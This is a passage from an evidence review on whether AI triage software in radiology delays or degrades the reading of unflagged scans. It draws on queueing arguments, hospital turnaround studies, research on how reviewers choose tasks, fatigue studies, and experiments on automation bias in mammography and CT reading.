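| Abnormal | Normal | 22 | 15 days | 50 days | 1.24 (0.83–1.84) |
| Normal | Abnormal | 53 | 46 days | 106 days | 2.27 (1.75–2.96) |
| Normal | Normal | 33 | 72 days | 177 days | 3.43 (2.47–4.75) |

The program called 55 of the 558 cancers normal, about a tenth, which happens to match the share in the running example. The people writing the reports recorded an abnormality in 22 of the 55. The other 33 patients waited a median of almost six months for a diagnosis.

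The queue does not explain those six months. The groups combine both arms, so many of the 55 X-rays presumably came from days without any reordering, though the researchers do not say how many. X-rays also waited only hours or days for a report, while the first and last groups differ by 139 days. Most of that difference must have arisen after the report, because a normal report gives the family doctor no reason to arrange a CT.

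The cancers probably differed as well. A tumour that neither a person nor a program detected was probably small, hidden behind another structure or perhaps not yet visible on an X-ray. Such cancers would take longer to diagnose under any reading order. The two judgements in the table are also not independent, because whoever wrote the report could see the program's result. If someone called an X-ray normal because the program had found nothing, that would be a reading error, and it could have happened just as easily on an "off" day.

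The 22 cancers in the second row are a fairer comparison for the 450, because in both groups the report was abnormal and could prompt further tests. The median time to diagnosis was 12 days longer for the 22. However, the confidence interval runs from 17% shorter to 84% longer, and even a real difference could arise because their findings were fainter and seemed less urgent.

Comparing the time to report unflagged cancers on "on" days versus "off" days would test whether reordering caused harmful delays. The trial has the data for this comparison, but with only 55 unflagged cancers, it could detect only a very large delay.

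### Pulmonary embolism in Chicago

Waits for chest CT scans at the University of Chicago were much shorter, and a delay of minutes could matter more. Thompson and colleagues compared turnaround times for scans that showed a pulmonary embolism before and after the hospital began using Aidoc's program. They analyzed 11,252 scans, 4,694 from before the change and 6,558 from after it. They also ran QuCAD, the FDA's queueing model, to check whether it would have predicted the result. The table gives average times in minutes.

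| | Before | After | Measured saving (95% confidence interval) | Predicted saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working hours | 68.9 | 46.7 | 22.2 (5.9 to 38.6) | 29.6 |
| Nights, weekends and holidays | 44.8 | 42.0 | 2.8 (−11.1 to 16.7) | 2.1 |

The saving outside working hours was not statistically significant, probably because there was little queue to skip. An examination of any kind arrived every 2.17 minutes on average during working hours and every 3.19 minutes at other times. Given the study's estimated reading times and three radiologists on duty, the radiologists would be busy about 95% of the time during working hours and 64% of the time outside them.

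The match with QuCAD's predictions is encouraging, but two things weaken it as a test. First, the hospital's records did not show how many radiologists were available at any moment. The radiologists in the study said there were usually three or four, and the predictions in the table assume three. With four, QuCAD would have predicted almost no saving during working hours either. Second, the measured saving is so imprecise that any prediction between about 6 and 39 minutes would have agreed with it.

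The researchers also had to exclude 5,327 of the original 16,579 scans because the timestamps showed the report finished before the scan. Staff entered the time of scan completion by hand, sometimes too late. The researchers think this had little effect on the difference between the two periods, since they applied the same exclusion rule to both. The hospital introduced the program for everyone at once, so other changes over the four years could also have affected turnaround.

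The study's inputs also allow a rough estimate of the delay to unflagged examinations. The program would have flagged only about 1 in 200 of the examinations in the queue, or about 1% of the reading work. By Cobham's formula, the rest would then wait about 1% longer. The average wait in such a queue is about 35 minutes in working hours, so the extra delay is roughly 20 seconds. The program in LungIMPACT flagged a much larger share, at least a fifth of the X-rays. A program that looks for one uncommon condition in a large mixed queue can therefore help the patients it flags a lot while barely delaying the others.

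Patients with a missed clot are worse off than that 20-second average suggests, because they lose the benefit that other patients with clots receive. At the program's reported sensitivity, they would make up about 9% of patients with clots, so long delays to their scans should show up in the slowest turnaround times among all scans with a clot. In working hours, the slowest 2.5% of scans with a clot took at least 425 minutes before the program and at least 199 minutes after it. Outside working hours, the same threshold rose slightly, from 175 minutes to 186. These figures show no sign that scans with missed clots waited far longer than before, although the comparison is indirect.

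Differences in workload may also explain why studies of pulmonary embolism disagree. Thompson and colleagues mention one hospital where the program saved 7 minutes, which was not statistically significant, and another where it saved a significant 12 minutes. Imaging Technology News (2023) describes reordering software that shortened both wait and turnaround times, again for scans that showed a clot.

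At the other extreme, Diagnostic Imaging's *Emerging AI Tool Improves Worklist Triage and CT Detection* describes a study of clots that radiologists found by chance on CT scans done for other reasons. The median time to detect and report these clots was 7,714 minutes (more than five days) in the ordinary workflow, 4,973 minutes when radiologists were looking out for such clots without software, and 87 minutes with a reordered worklist. When ordinary waits are that long, a flagged scan can move ahead of many unflagged ones.

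### When reading gets faster as well

In a study at Changi General Hospital in Singapore, every group of X-rays had a shorter turnaround when radiologists worked from a sorted list, which seems at first to contradict the conservation law. In *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times* (Sridharan, Png and colleagues, 2026), eight radiologists reported the same 1,054 chest X-rays twice. They first worked in order of arrival without software. Four weeks later, they worked through a list that a program had sorted into four levels of urgency. The lowest level, "normal", contained X-rays in which the program had detected none of its ten target findings. The table shows the median turnaround in minutes.

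| Program's category | X-rays | Order of arrival | Reordered, with report tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 28 | 563 | 19 |
| Urgent | 442 | 700 | 53 |
| Nonurgent | 169 | 684 | 65 |
| Normal | 415 | 672 | 64 |

In the second session the radiologists also had to use a tool that turned the program's findings into a draft report. The median time from opening an X-ray to finishing the report fell from 2 minutes to 32 seconds overall, and from 2 minutes to 12 seconds for the "normal" group. Because reading times changed, the conservation law does not apply, and even X-rays at the back of the list could be reported sooner.

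The effect of the order is still visible in the second session, when radiologists finished the critical X-rays about 45 minutes before the normal ones. In the first session, the groups did not differ significantly. The study can't show how long the normal X-rays would have waited if the radiologists had used the reordered list with their usual reporting method. Sridharan and colleagues acknowledge that they could not separate the effects of the two changes.

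Faster reporting probably does not explain the whole improvement either. Each radiologist averaged about 132 X-rays, so saving a minute and a half on each would save a little over three hours, but the median turnaround fell by more than ten. The radiologists worked from the hospital's live worklist in the first session and from a stored set of X-rays in the second, which may account for some of the difference.

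The study's turnaround times are also a poor guide to what patients experience, because the clock started when the radiologist began a reporting session and left out any time the X-ray had already been waiting. The researchers measured the wait between the start of the session and the opening of each X-ray, which fell from a median of 687 minutes to 42, but they could not break it down by category. They warn that a department with fewer radiologists might put off the normal and nonurgent X-rays, which would then take longer.

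### Displaying a flag and moving the item

Software can delay unflagged items only if it changes what people read first. An older study of head CT scans, by O'Neill and colleagues, shows that a flag alone may not do that. *Should Artificial Intelligence Tell Radiologists Which Study to Read Next?*, a commentary by Bhalla and O'Connor (2021), discusses the study. Between September 2017 and March 2019, a busy neuroradiology department introduced in three stages a program for detecting bleeding inside the skull. Alerts first appeared in a pop-up window on a separate monitor. The program then marked the scans in the worklist, and finally the department used the marks to reorder the list.

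Neither the pop-up nor the mark affected waiting or turnaround times. Once the department reordered the list, flagged scans waited an average of 12.0 minutes and unflagged ones 15.5, adjusted for queue length. The gap was largest for routine scans, which started with the lowest priority.

This suggests that a hospital that only displays flags may unintentionally protect its unflagged scans from delay, because radiologists still read in much the same order as before. According to Health Imaging's report on the commentary, the study covered only one type of scan and left out examinations outside normal hours, so the 3.4-minute gap may not apply to a mixed worklist or a night shift. The gap is also between two groups of scans from the same period, so it does not show how much longer the unflagged scans waited than they would have without reordering.

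### Studies that timed unflagged scans

Two other studies of bleeding inside the skull report much larger gaps. Arbabshirani, Fornwalt and colleagues (2018), in *Advanced machine learning in action*, used a program to reorder 347 routine head CT scans in early 2017. The program moved 94 of them to the highest priority, and radiologists interpreted these after a median of 19 minutes, compared with 512 minutes (about eight and a half hours) for the scans that stayed routine.

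The program's sensitivity was only 70%. Of the 94 scans it moved up, 60 showed bleeding, so it must have missed about 26 other bleeds, or roughly one in every ten routine scans. If those patients waited about as long as the rest of the routine group, a typical one waited more than eight hours for an interpretation. The program did nothing to help them, though they may have waited just as long before the hospital had it.

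In *Implementation of Machine Learning Software on the Radiology Worklist*, Ginat (2021) examined 8,723 head CT scans at the University of Chicago. Aidoc's program flagged 1,829 of them. Ginat measured the time from the end of each scan until one of five participating radiologists opened it.

| Patient location | Flagged, average (median) | Unflagged, average (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency department | 72 min (14) | 85 min (16) |
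| Inpatient | 352 min (298) | 390 min (298) |
| Outpatient | 70 min (35) | 674 min (326) |

The difference for emergency patants was not statistically significant. Ginat attributes this to radiologists already reading those scans quickly, whatever they show. Radiologists at this hospital normally read outpatient scans last, so a flag makes a much bigger difference for those scans.

Most of the ten-hour gap between flagged and unflagged outpatients is time that the flagged patients gained, not delay to the unflagged ones. Only 39 of the 418 outpatient scans were flagged, and the average wait across all 418 was about 618 minutes. If reordering only shifted time within this group, both flagged and unflagged scans would have waited about 618 minutes on average without it, and reordering would have delayed the unflagged ones by about 56 minutes each. The true delay could be smaller, because some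 of it may have fallen on the radiologists' other examinations. Ginat has no data from before the program was in use, so he could not measure the delay directly.

The unflagged scans in his study also included some with bleeding. His accuracy figures imply there were more than 200, but he does not give their waiting times separately. Thompson and colleagues do not give separate times for missed clots, and Sridharan and colleagues do not give them for X-rays that the program wrongly classed as normal. LungIMPACT gives times for 55 unflagged cancers, but these are measured to the CT scan and the diagnosis, not to the report.

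In *Systematic Review of Artificial Intelligence for Abnormality Detection in High-volume Neuroimaging*, Agarwal, Wood and colleagues (2023) searched for studies published up to September 2021 and found only 16 that met their standards for realistic test data and validation. In three of these, hospitals had put the software into their clinical pathways, to sort scans before reading or to catch discrepancies afterwards. The reviewers concluded that these three studies had not explored the full consequences of using the software.

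Missed cases are hard to time because someone has to find them first. In the study of clots found by chance, the researchers did not re-examine scans that both the radiologist and the software had called negative, so they acknowledge that they may have undercounted the misses. Timing the unflagged items as a group doesn't require finding the misses, so Ginat needed only the times when each scan finished and when a radiologist first opened it.

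## How reviewers choose what to read next and how long to spend

The queueing formulas assume that reviewers open items in list order. Where the software lets them open any item, reviewers can take a later arrival before an earlier one simply because they prefer it. In a trial at 46 English breast screening centres, reported in *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings* (Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues, 2016), software displayed each batch of mammograms in a set order. Readers departed from that order for about 92,000 of 1.2 million screenings, or 7.6%. They had little obvious reason to, since a typical batch covered only 35 women and the batches weren't sorted by urgency.

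### Radiologists who leave the order of their queue

Ibanez, Clark and colleagues (2018), in *Discretionary Task Ordering*, analysed 2.4 million cases at a large radiology practice. Each radiologist had a separate queue and was expected to read it in order of arrival. The researchers counted a deviation whenever a radiologist opened a case other than the first in the queue. Radiologists deviated mainly to group similar cases and to take the ones they expected to finish fastest. They also deviated more as they gained experience.

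Ibanez and colleagues found that both habits slowed the radiologists down, although they seem efficient. A simple comparison of reading times could mislead, because radiologists may choose unusual cases when they leave the order. But the radiology practice assigned cases to queues at random, so chance partly determined whether a temptingly short case was waiting. The researchers used that variation to estimate the effect of leaving the order itself.

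According to estimates in the study's online appendix, a radiologist with no earlier cases on record took about 8% longer on a case chosen out of order than on a similar one taken in turn. The increase was about 12% if the chosen case was the one likely to be quickest, and about 6% if it was the same type as the last. When two similar cases happened to come up in succession, the second took about 1% less time. Repetition therefore saved some time, but much less than choosing a case out of order added.

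Health Imaging's *Rads who march their own worklist beat* reports that the study found 13% longer reading times overall and 2,494 lost hours a year, probably because looking through the list and choosing a case takes time. The loss doesn't seem to build up, since radiologists who had deviated more in the past were no slower on their current case.

Small losses of this kind matter a great deal in a busy queue. Suppose the reviewer in the running example takes half of all items out of order, and each of those takes 8% longer. The average reading time grows by 4%, which raises utilisation from 0.95 to 0.988. The average wait then rises from 95 minutes to about seven hours. A real reviewer would probably speed up before the queue got that long, but everyone in it would still wait longer because of the time spent choosing.

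Choosing a case out of order should still take time when software has ordered the list, because a person still has to look through it. Radiologists may do it less often, though, since a flag at the top gives them a better reason to follow the order than an early arrival time does. Below the flagged cases, the list may be much like the ones in this study.

### Easier patients on busy shifts

Emergency physicians make a similar choice when they pick their next patient. *Task Selection and Workload* (KC, Staats and colleagues, 2017 working paper; revised version in *Management Science*, 2020) examined two years of records from one busy American hospital, covering more than 90,000 visits. A triage nurse graded each patient's acuity, or how serious the condition appeared. Physicians then chose patients from a shared electronic queue.

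Physicians had 4.3 patients in their care on average. With each additional patient, the odds that the physician next picked a low-acuity patient rose by 18%. At that rate, going from two patients to seven would more than double the odds. Picking low-acuity patients raised productivity in the short run because, by the study's estimates, at an average workload they needed a little over half as much time in the physician's care as high-acuity patients.

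The long-run result was the opposite. KC and colleagues split the physicians in half by how strongly they turned to easy patients when busy. Those with the stronger tendency took 5.6% longer per patient, after adjustment for difficulty, and generated about 6% less billable work per patient. The researchers think physicians who avoid hard cases miss chances to learn. That may be right, but the study compares different people, and physicians who are slow for other reasons may be more inclined to choose easy patients when the waiting room fills up.

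The paper also reports a laboratory experiment in which 14% of participants with a high workload chose the harder of two tasks, compared with 39% of those with a low workload. This result deserves less weight. After critics disputed the data in some other work by Francesca Gino, one of the paper's authors, researchers who had published with her recorded where their joint data came from on a site called Many Co-Authors. Her three co-authors on this paper state there that she was involved in collecting the laboratory data and that they never had the raw files. They also state that she had no part in collecting the hospital data, so the doubt does not extend to the main finding.

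The emergency department's queue resembles a flagged worklist in that the physicians knew which patients the nurse had graded as more serious. When they were busy, they tended to choose patients graded as less serious. If radiologists do the same, some unflagged scans will benefit, since many of them look quick. Reviewers put off work that looks slow, which can include both flagged and unflagged items.

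### Pay, difficult cases and phone calls

Payment can have the same effect. WVU Today's *As patients wait for imaging results WVU research links delays* (2023) describes a study of radiologists who worked from home and chose scans from a shared online pool. They often took lower-priority scans that paid well for the effort involved ahead of higher-priority scans that paid less well. Together, these choices delayed the higher-priority patients. AuntMinnie's *Teleradiology workflow protocols may delay healthcare* explains that remote radiologists may earn a fee for each examination, however long it takes, whereas hospitals usually pay a salary.

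Quiroga, one of the researchers, told Imaging Technology News that the platform could hide well-paid routine scans that are far from their target times whenever urgent scans are about to miss theirs. This would protect the urgent patients, but on a list ordered by software it would also remove the only advantage that quick unflagged scans have. If the software had missed a case among them, how soon it was read would then depend entirely on its target time, which may have been set for patients with nothing seriously wrong.

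Some radiologists also avoid cases that they expect to be difficult. According to Health Imaging's *How to prevent cherry picking on radiology worklists*, experienced radiologists know which cases will be difficult, and several vendors now sell software that assigns a mix of easy and complex cases in a set order. Rusou, Amar and Ayal (2020), in *The psychology of task management*, proposed that people in general prefer smaller tasks and keep choosing them even when doing so is less efficient.

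A phone call from a ward differs from other reasons to read scans out of order because it brings information that the list doesn't contain. A doctor worried about a patient can ask for the scan to be read now, whether or not the software flagged it. Such calls probably catch some of the cases that software misses. They can't help a patient whose doctor also thinks nothing is wrong, and each call slightly delays the remaining scans.

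### How long the unpopular items wait

Cobham's formula extends to three groups, so it can show how much reviewers' choices might add to the delay the software causes. Suppose reviewers in the running example read flagged items first, then the unflagged items they don't mind reading, and leave the rest until nothing else is waiting. All items still take 5 minutes on average. These are the average waits at a utilisation of 0.95.

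| Share of unflagged items that reviewers put off | Flagged | Other unflagged | Put off |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3 min | 107 min | – |
| One in ten | 5.3 min | 40 min | 709 min |
| Half | 5.3 min | 11 min | 202 min |

The software alone added 12 minutes to the average wait for unflagged items. When reviewers also put off one unflagged item in ten, those items wait nearly 12 hours, while the other unflagged items wait less than they would have without any software. The fewer items reviewers put off, the longer each of those items waits, because almost all other work that arrives goes ahead of it.

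Real reviewers are not this consistent, so the last column is closer to a worst case than a forecast. The table still shows why an average over all unflagged items can be misleading. The average wait barely changes across the three rows for either flagged or unflagged items, so a department that tracked only those two averages would not notice that some scans had been waiting since the previous shift.

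### Reading faster when the queue is long

Reviewers also adjust how long they spend on each item. In their appendix, Ibanez and colleagues report that each one-unit increase in queue size, presumably one more waiting case, was associated with about 3% less reading time and a 1.8 percentage point higher chance of deviating from the queue order. Longer queues therefore seem to make radiologists read faster and choose their own order more often. KC and colleagues likewise found that patients spent less time in a physician's care when the physician had more patients.

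It is harder to establish whether working faster also makes the work worse, because reading times and lengths of stay don't measure what a person overlooked.

Patent examination offers some evidence on this, because the US patent office gives examiners less time per application as they are promoted. Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, followed individual examiners through promotions. With less time, examiners scrutinised applications less and granted more of them, and the additional patents appeared to be of below-average quality. Granting a patent is like reporting a scan as normal, because both let the item through. But examiners work for hours on an application under a fixed allowance, whereas a radiologist can slow down when a scan looks odd, so the effect is unlikely to be the same size in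 radiology.

### Early and late in a session

A reader may have been working for hours before reaching an item near the end of a list. In laboratory experiments, people who watch for rare signals often detect fewer of them as time passes, which psychologists call the *vigilance decrement*. The English mammography trial tested whether this happens in practice.

Two readers examine every mammogram in the English programme. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues randomised 37,724 batches so that the two readers worked in either the same order or opposite orders. If attention fades during a batch, opposite orders should catch more cancers, because the mammograms one reader sees late are the ones the other sees early. The trial included 1,207,633 women and 360 readers.

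Reading in opposite orders made no detectable difference to how often readers found cancer. They found it in 0.88% of women when they read in opposite orders and 0.87% when they read in the same order, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.02 to 0.04 percentage points. That interval excludes the increase the researchers had expected before the trial, which was one extra cancer per 2,000 women, or 0.05 points.

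The comparison between arms tests only indirectly whether late mammograms get a worse reading. Comparing positions within a batch is more direct. The first reader's chance of detecting a cancer was almost the same at the 40th position as at the first, while the share of women whom that reader wanted to recall for more tests fell from 6.4% to 4.6%. The drop in recalls was almost entirely a drop in false alarms.

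A batch of 40 takes only 20 to 30 minutes, which may be too short for attention to fade. In *Fatigue and Vigilance in Medical Experts Detecting Breast Cancer*, Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) therefore used the trial's data to follow readers through up to 200 mammograms without a break of 20 minutes or more. They also counted cancers found in the three years after screening to estimate how many the readers had missed.

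| Mammograms since last break | Recall rate | Average reading time |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 4.66% | 73.7 s |
| 100th | 3.69% | 60.6 s |
| 200th | 3.24% | 55.1 s |

Reading time fell by a quarter, and sensitivity did not change significantly. Recalls and reading time declined in the same way whether readers worked forwards or backwards through a batch, so differences between the women at the front and the rest did not cause the decline.

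The sensitivity result is less precise than one might expect from a study of this size. The researchers estimated the change in the odds of detection for every five additional mammograms. Compounded over 200 additional mammograms, their confidence interval runs from about a fifth lower to about 3% higher. Screening found about 81% of the cancers in the study, and the lower end of the interval would mean a fall to about 77%. The data are therefore compatible with no loss of sensitivity, or with a loss large enough to matter in a national programme.

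A Norwegian study of 610,104 women, described by Taylor-Phillips and colleagues, did find a drop in detection. Over the first 100 cases in a session, the rate of detected cancers fell by 5% and false alarms fell by 19%. The Norwegian researchers attributed about a sixth of the fall in detection to faster reading. They could not rule out that radiologists had moved difficult cases to later in the session, or that the first half of a batch included more women with cancer. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that readers in both countries became more reluctant to recall women, but that this led them to miss more cancers in Norway, where readers already recalled fewer women with cancer and spent less time on each case.

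Ibanez and Toffel (2020), in *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment*, found that food-safety inspectors cited fewer violations at each successive inspection of the day, and fewer when an inspection was likely to make them finish late. Mammogram readers also raised fewer concerns as the day went on, but biopsies and later diagnoses showed that most of the concerns they stopped raising were unjustified. There is usually no such later test for a kitchen, so inspectors may well have missed violations that they would have caught in the morning.

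The English trial is therefore good evidence against a general claim that people read late items badly, but it covers a narrower situation than the question about unflagged items. Its readers were specialists who looked for one disease on one kind of image, took breaks when they liked and knew that a colleague would also read every case. A radiologist at the end of a night shift may have none of these advantages. Newer breast imaging also produces hundreds of views per woman instead of four, and RSNA's *Radiologist Fatigue, Experience Affect Breast Imaging Call Backs* suggests that the effect of fatigue on reading such images may depend on the radiologist's experience.

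The most important difference is that a woman's position in the batch was unrelated to her risk of cancer, whereas someone reading a list that software has reordered knows that the last items are there because they got low scores.

### Whether reviewers postpone unflagged items

In the hospital studies, flagged scans went ahead of unflagged ones once a department had reordered its list. Readers also speed up late in a session and when the queue is long, though in England this had no detectable effect on how many cancers they found. Unflagged items may therefore get a hurried reading because they come late, look routine and are easy to postpone, but these findings do not establish that whole sequence.

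This part of the argument is mostly inference, because none of the studies of reviewers' choices compared flagged and unflagged items on a list that software had ordered. The studies show that people postpone work that is slow, hard or badly paid, but a missing flag does not make a scan any of those things. An unflagged chest X-ray may be the quickest item on the list, so a radiologist who wants to shorten the list might read it early.

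The main concern is an unflagged item that also looks like hard work, such as a long follow-up scan of a patient with several old abnormalities, because neither the software nor the reader's preferences would move it forward. Software may also miss more findings in complicated scans like these. If so, true cases would be more common among the postponed items than among unflagged items as a whole, but no study described here has tested this.

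If a hospital's worklist software logs when each scan arrived and when someone opened it, the hospital could measure how often radiologists read unflagged scans out of order. For each unflagged scan, staff could count how many later unflagged arrivals a radiologist opened first, and compare that count across types of scan, shifts and queue lengths. The software gives none of those later scans priority, so a reviewer chose to open each one early, unless another rule, such as a higher priority for emergency patients, moved it up.

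## How the absence of a flag changes the way an item is read

In the third route to harm, someone reads the item but misses the finding. A missing flag can make this more likely because it gives the reader a reason to expect no finding before looking.

### Reliance and compliance

Joachim Meyer distinguished two responses to a warning system in *Effects of Warning Validity and Proximity on Responses to Warnings* (2001) and developed the idea in *Conceptual Issues in the Study of Dynamic Hazard Warnings* (2004). *Compliance* means acting on a warning when one appears. *Reliance* means treating the absence of a warning as a sign that nothing is wrong. A nurse who goes to a bed because its monitor is sounding is complying, and one who stays away because the monitor is quiet is relying on it.

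People can comply readily with flags but rely little on their absence, or the reverse, partly because they learn the two from different experiences. The radiologist in the running example sees 98 false flags in every 1,000 items and soon learns how far to trust a flag. The software misses only 2 cases in the same 1,000, and the radiologist learns of a miss only by catching it or when the patient comes back. Someone who relies too much on the absence of a flag may therefore go on doing so for years.

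Relying on the software can affect how someone reads an unflagged item in two ways. The reader may stop searching sooner and never look at the right spot, or may look there, see something faint and dismiss it, because without a flag they want stronger evidence before reporting a finding. The rarity of findings can cause both effects even without software.

### How much reassurance is justified

A reader can rationally take some reassurance from a missing flag. In the running example, the odds that an item is a true case are 20 to 980, or 1 to 49, before the software runs. Among unflagged items they are 2 to 882, or 1 to 441, so the missing flag divides the odds by nine. The *likelihood ratio* of a negative result is therefore 1/9, which is the share of true cases left unflagged (0.1) divided by the share of other items left unflagged (0.9). To be as sure as before when reporting a finding,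 the reader now needs evidence from the image that is nine times as strong.

But the factor of nine is an average over all true cases. Suppose the software catches only 40% of faint cancers and its specificity is still 90%. For a faint shadow, the ratio is then 0.6 / 0.9, or two thirds, so the reader needs evidence only one and a half times as strong. Readers who apply the software's overall accuracy to a faint shadow will dismiss it too easily.

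Psychologists have studied excessive reliance on automation under the name *complacency*. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had volunteers steer and manage fuel by hand in a simulated flying task while an automated system monitored the engine gauges. The volunteers also had to catch any faults the system missed. They caught far fewer of these when the system's reliability stayed constant than when it varied, but caught nearly all of them when watching the gauges was their only job. A radiologist with a ringing phone and a long worklist is closer to the volunteers doing several tasks at once, although reading a scan takes more active effort than glancing at a gauge.

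Moray and Inagaki objected in *Attention and Complacency* (2000) that a missed fault does not prove that anyone checked too little. Even a person who divides their attention optimally will sometimes be looking elsewhere when something goes wrong. Before calling anyone complacent, researchers would have to work out the optimal rate of checking and show that the person checked less often.

The objection has some force for unflagged items. Suppose, for illustration, that an extra minute on an item raises the chance of finding a true case by 20 percentage points. If readers spend that minute on each of the 116 flagged items, they find 3.6 more cases, at about half an hour of extra reading per case. If they spend it on each of the 884 unflagged items, they find 0.4 more, at about 37 hours per case. A department that is short of time may therefore be right to read unflagged items faster, but it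 can't then claim that reordering is safe because people read everything as carefully as before. Without an explicit rule, each reader decides alone how much less care is acceptable.

### Mammograms on which the software missed the cancer

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct recent test, an eye-tracking experiment. Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham published the full results in *Radiology* in July 2026. Ten NHS breast screening readers, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without software. Six weeks later they read the same mammograms with a commercial program from Lunit, which marked any region it scored at 10 or more out of 100 for suspicion. The researchers deliberately chose many cases that the program got wrong. It missed the cancer on 14 mammograms and wrongly marked something on another 14.

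| | Without software | With software |
|---|---|---|
| Median sensitivity, 14 cancers the program missed | 71% | 39% |
| Median specificity, 14 mammograms it wrongly marked | 21% | 39% |
| Fixations per second, cancers the program missed | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| Length of each fixation, wrongly marked mammograms | 0.56 s | 0.54 s |

A typical reader thus found 10 of the 14 cancers unaided and only 5 or 6 with the program. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports the shorter fixations (pauses of the eye on one place) for the missed cancers, but the researchers' abstract reports them for the wrongly marked mammograms, as in the table.

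Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, quotes the researchers' explanation that readers missed cancers because they searched less where the program had failed to mark the right area. The gaze figures seem too small to support this on their own. According to AuntMinnie, readers took a median of 25 seconds over mammograms with no marks. In that time, the difference in fixation rate amounts to less than one fixation, yet the number of cancers found fell by almost half. Unless the lost fixation was often the one that would have landed on the cancer, many readers probably looked at the cancer and decided it was harmless. An average fixation rate over the whole mammogram can't show which happened.

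Other eye-tracking studies disagree on how marks change a search. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), Gommers and colleagues found that radiologists with software support spent more time on suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast, and detected cancer more accurately. A pilot study of chest X-rays, *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, found that readers located abnormalities sooner when software drew boxes around them, but took longer over the whole image. Marks therefore don't always narrow the search, and when they do, the reading isn't always worse.

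The fixed order of the rounds is a more serious problem for the Nottingham experiment. Everyone read without the program first, so anything else that changed over six weeks could have affected the results. With the program, readers recalled fewer women in both groups of difficult cases, including those where it had wrongly marked something. They may have become more reluctant to recall anyone, or low scores may have reassured them. AuntMinnie shows a normal mammogram that six of the ten readers marked as suspicious without the program and only two marked with it. The program had displayed three prompts scoring 35% or less.

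Two findings are evidence against a general change between rounds. Taib and colleagues told Hall's outlet that gaze changed only when the program was wrong. An older experiment on computer-aided detection, by Alberdi and colleagues in 2004, used separate groups of readers, so a change between rounds could not explain its results. On cancers that the software had missed, readers with the software were right 21% of the time and readers without it 46%. That difference is close to the one in Nottingham.

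The size of the effect in a clinic is hard to estimate from this experiment because the mix of cases was so different. Two thirds of the 60 mammograms showed cancer, compared with fewer than 1 in 100 in the English screening programme, and the software missed 35% of the cancers. Readers who noticed how often it was wrong may have trusted it less than they would trust software that is usually right, in which case the experiment would understate the problem. But if the selected cancers were unusually faint, readers would be more easily swayed by a missing flag, and the experiment could overstate it. The software may also have marked something harmless elsewhere on some of the 14 mammograms, so not all of them are equivalent to a scan with no flag.

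Experience seems to help only partly. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists received ratings from a sham program. When the rating was wrong, the share of correct answers fell from 82% to 46% among very experienced radiologists and from 80% to 20% among inexperienced ones. However, these radiologists saw a definite wrong rating, which is a stronger influence than a missing flag.

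### When the result stays on file

Readers may also go along with software because disagreeing with it leaves a record. Researchers in Rhode Island examined this between 2020 and 2022 by showing radiologists the same 90 chest X-rays four times, and analysed the answers of five of the radiologists. The researchers invented the "AI results" and chose four X-rays with lung cancer to label as normal.

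Without any AI result, the radiologists missed 2.7% of these cancers. They missed 33.0% when the researchers said the result would stay in the patient's file and 26.7% when they said it would be deleted. The difference between these two figures was not statistically significant, which is unsurprising with only 20 readings in each condition. The false alarm rate was 86.0% when the result would be kept and 80.5% when it would be deleted, a small but statistically significant difference.

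The experiment only weakly supports the idea that deleting the result would protect unflagged patients, because most of the harm remained when the radiologists believed nobody would see the result again. The set-up was also harsher than ordinary triage, because the word "Normal" appeared on the image and the experimenter read it aloud. The session without AI always came first, as in Nottingham.

### Emboli that radiologists diagnosed without a flag

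Results from ordinary hospital work look less alarming. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed CT scans for suspected pulmonary embolism at eight sites of a large academic health system, which introduced the software between August 2019 and July 2022. The software moved each flagged scan to the top of the reading list with an orange alert and left each unflagged scan in its place with a grey indicator. The researchers had software results for 53,880 scans, shown here per 1,000.

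| | Radiologist diagnosed embolism | Radiologist did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 89.2 | 17.4 | 106.6 |
| Unflagged | 15.7 | 877.7 | 893.4 |

Radiologists diagnosed an embolism in about 1.6% of all scans despite the absence of a flag. These scans account for 15% of all the emboli they diagnosed. If the radiologists had accepted every negative result, both figures would be zero.

Tiredness at night did not noticeably change this. Radiologists diagnosed an embolism in 1.8% of unflagged scans on day and evening shifts and in 1.7% at night, a difference that chance could easily explain. The rates on weekends and weekdays were also similar.

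The researchers report that radiologists agreed with 97% of negative results when each radiologist is weighted equally, and 98.2% when each scan is. Neither figure is in itself evidence of deference, because emboli are so rare among unflagged scans that agreement would be high whatever the radiologists did. In the running example, someone who finds both unflagged cases and raises no false alarms agrees with the software on 882 of 884 items, or 99.8%. Someone who finds neither agrees on 100%, so perfect reading and complete deference differ by only 0.2 percentage points. Sánchez similarly notes that when clinicians almost never override software, they may be accepting its results uncritically, but the program may also be accurate or the cases easy.

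The study can't measure deference because it has no independent second reading to show how many unflagged emboli the radiologists missed. That number can be roughly estimated from the program's sensitivity. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues cite a pooled sensitivity of 88% for programs of this kind. If this program was equally sensitive, and the radiologists confirmed every real embolus it flagged, it would have left about 12 emboli unflagged per 1,000 scans. The radiologists diagnosed almost 16 unflagged emboli per 1,000 scans, so they don't seem to have overlooked many. But if the sensitivity was 75%, there would have been about 30, and the radiologists would have missed nearly half.

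Some of the 16 diagnoses may also have been wrong. Among those patients who had another scan within 30 days, 54% had a repeat scan that both the radiologist and the software read as negative. Clots can dissolve with treatment, so a negative repeat scan doesn't necessarily mean the first diagnosis was wrong. Even when the radiologist and the software had both found an embolism on the first scan, both found one again on only 36% of the repeat scans.

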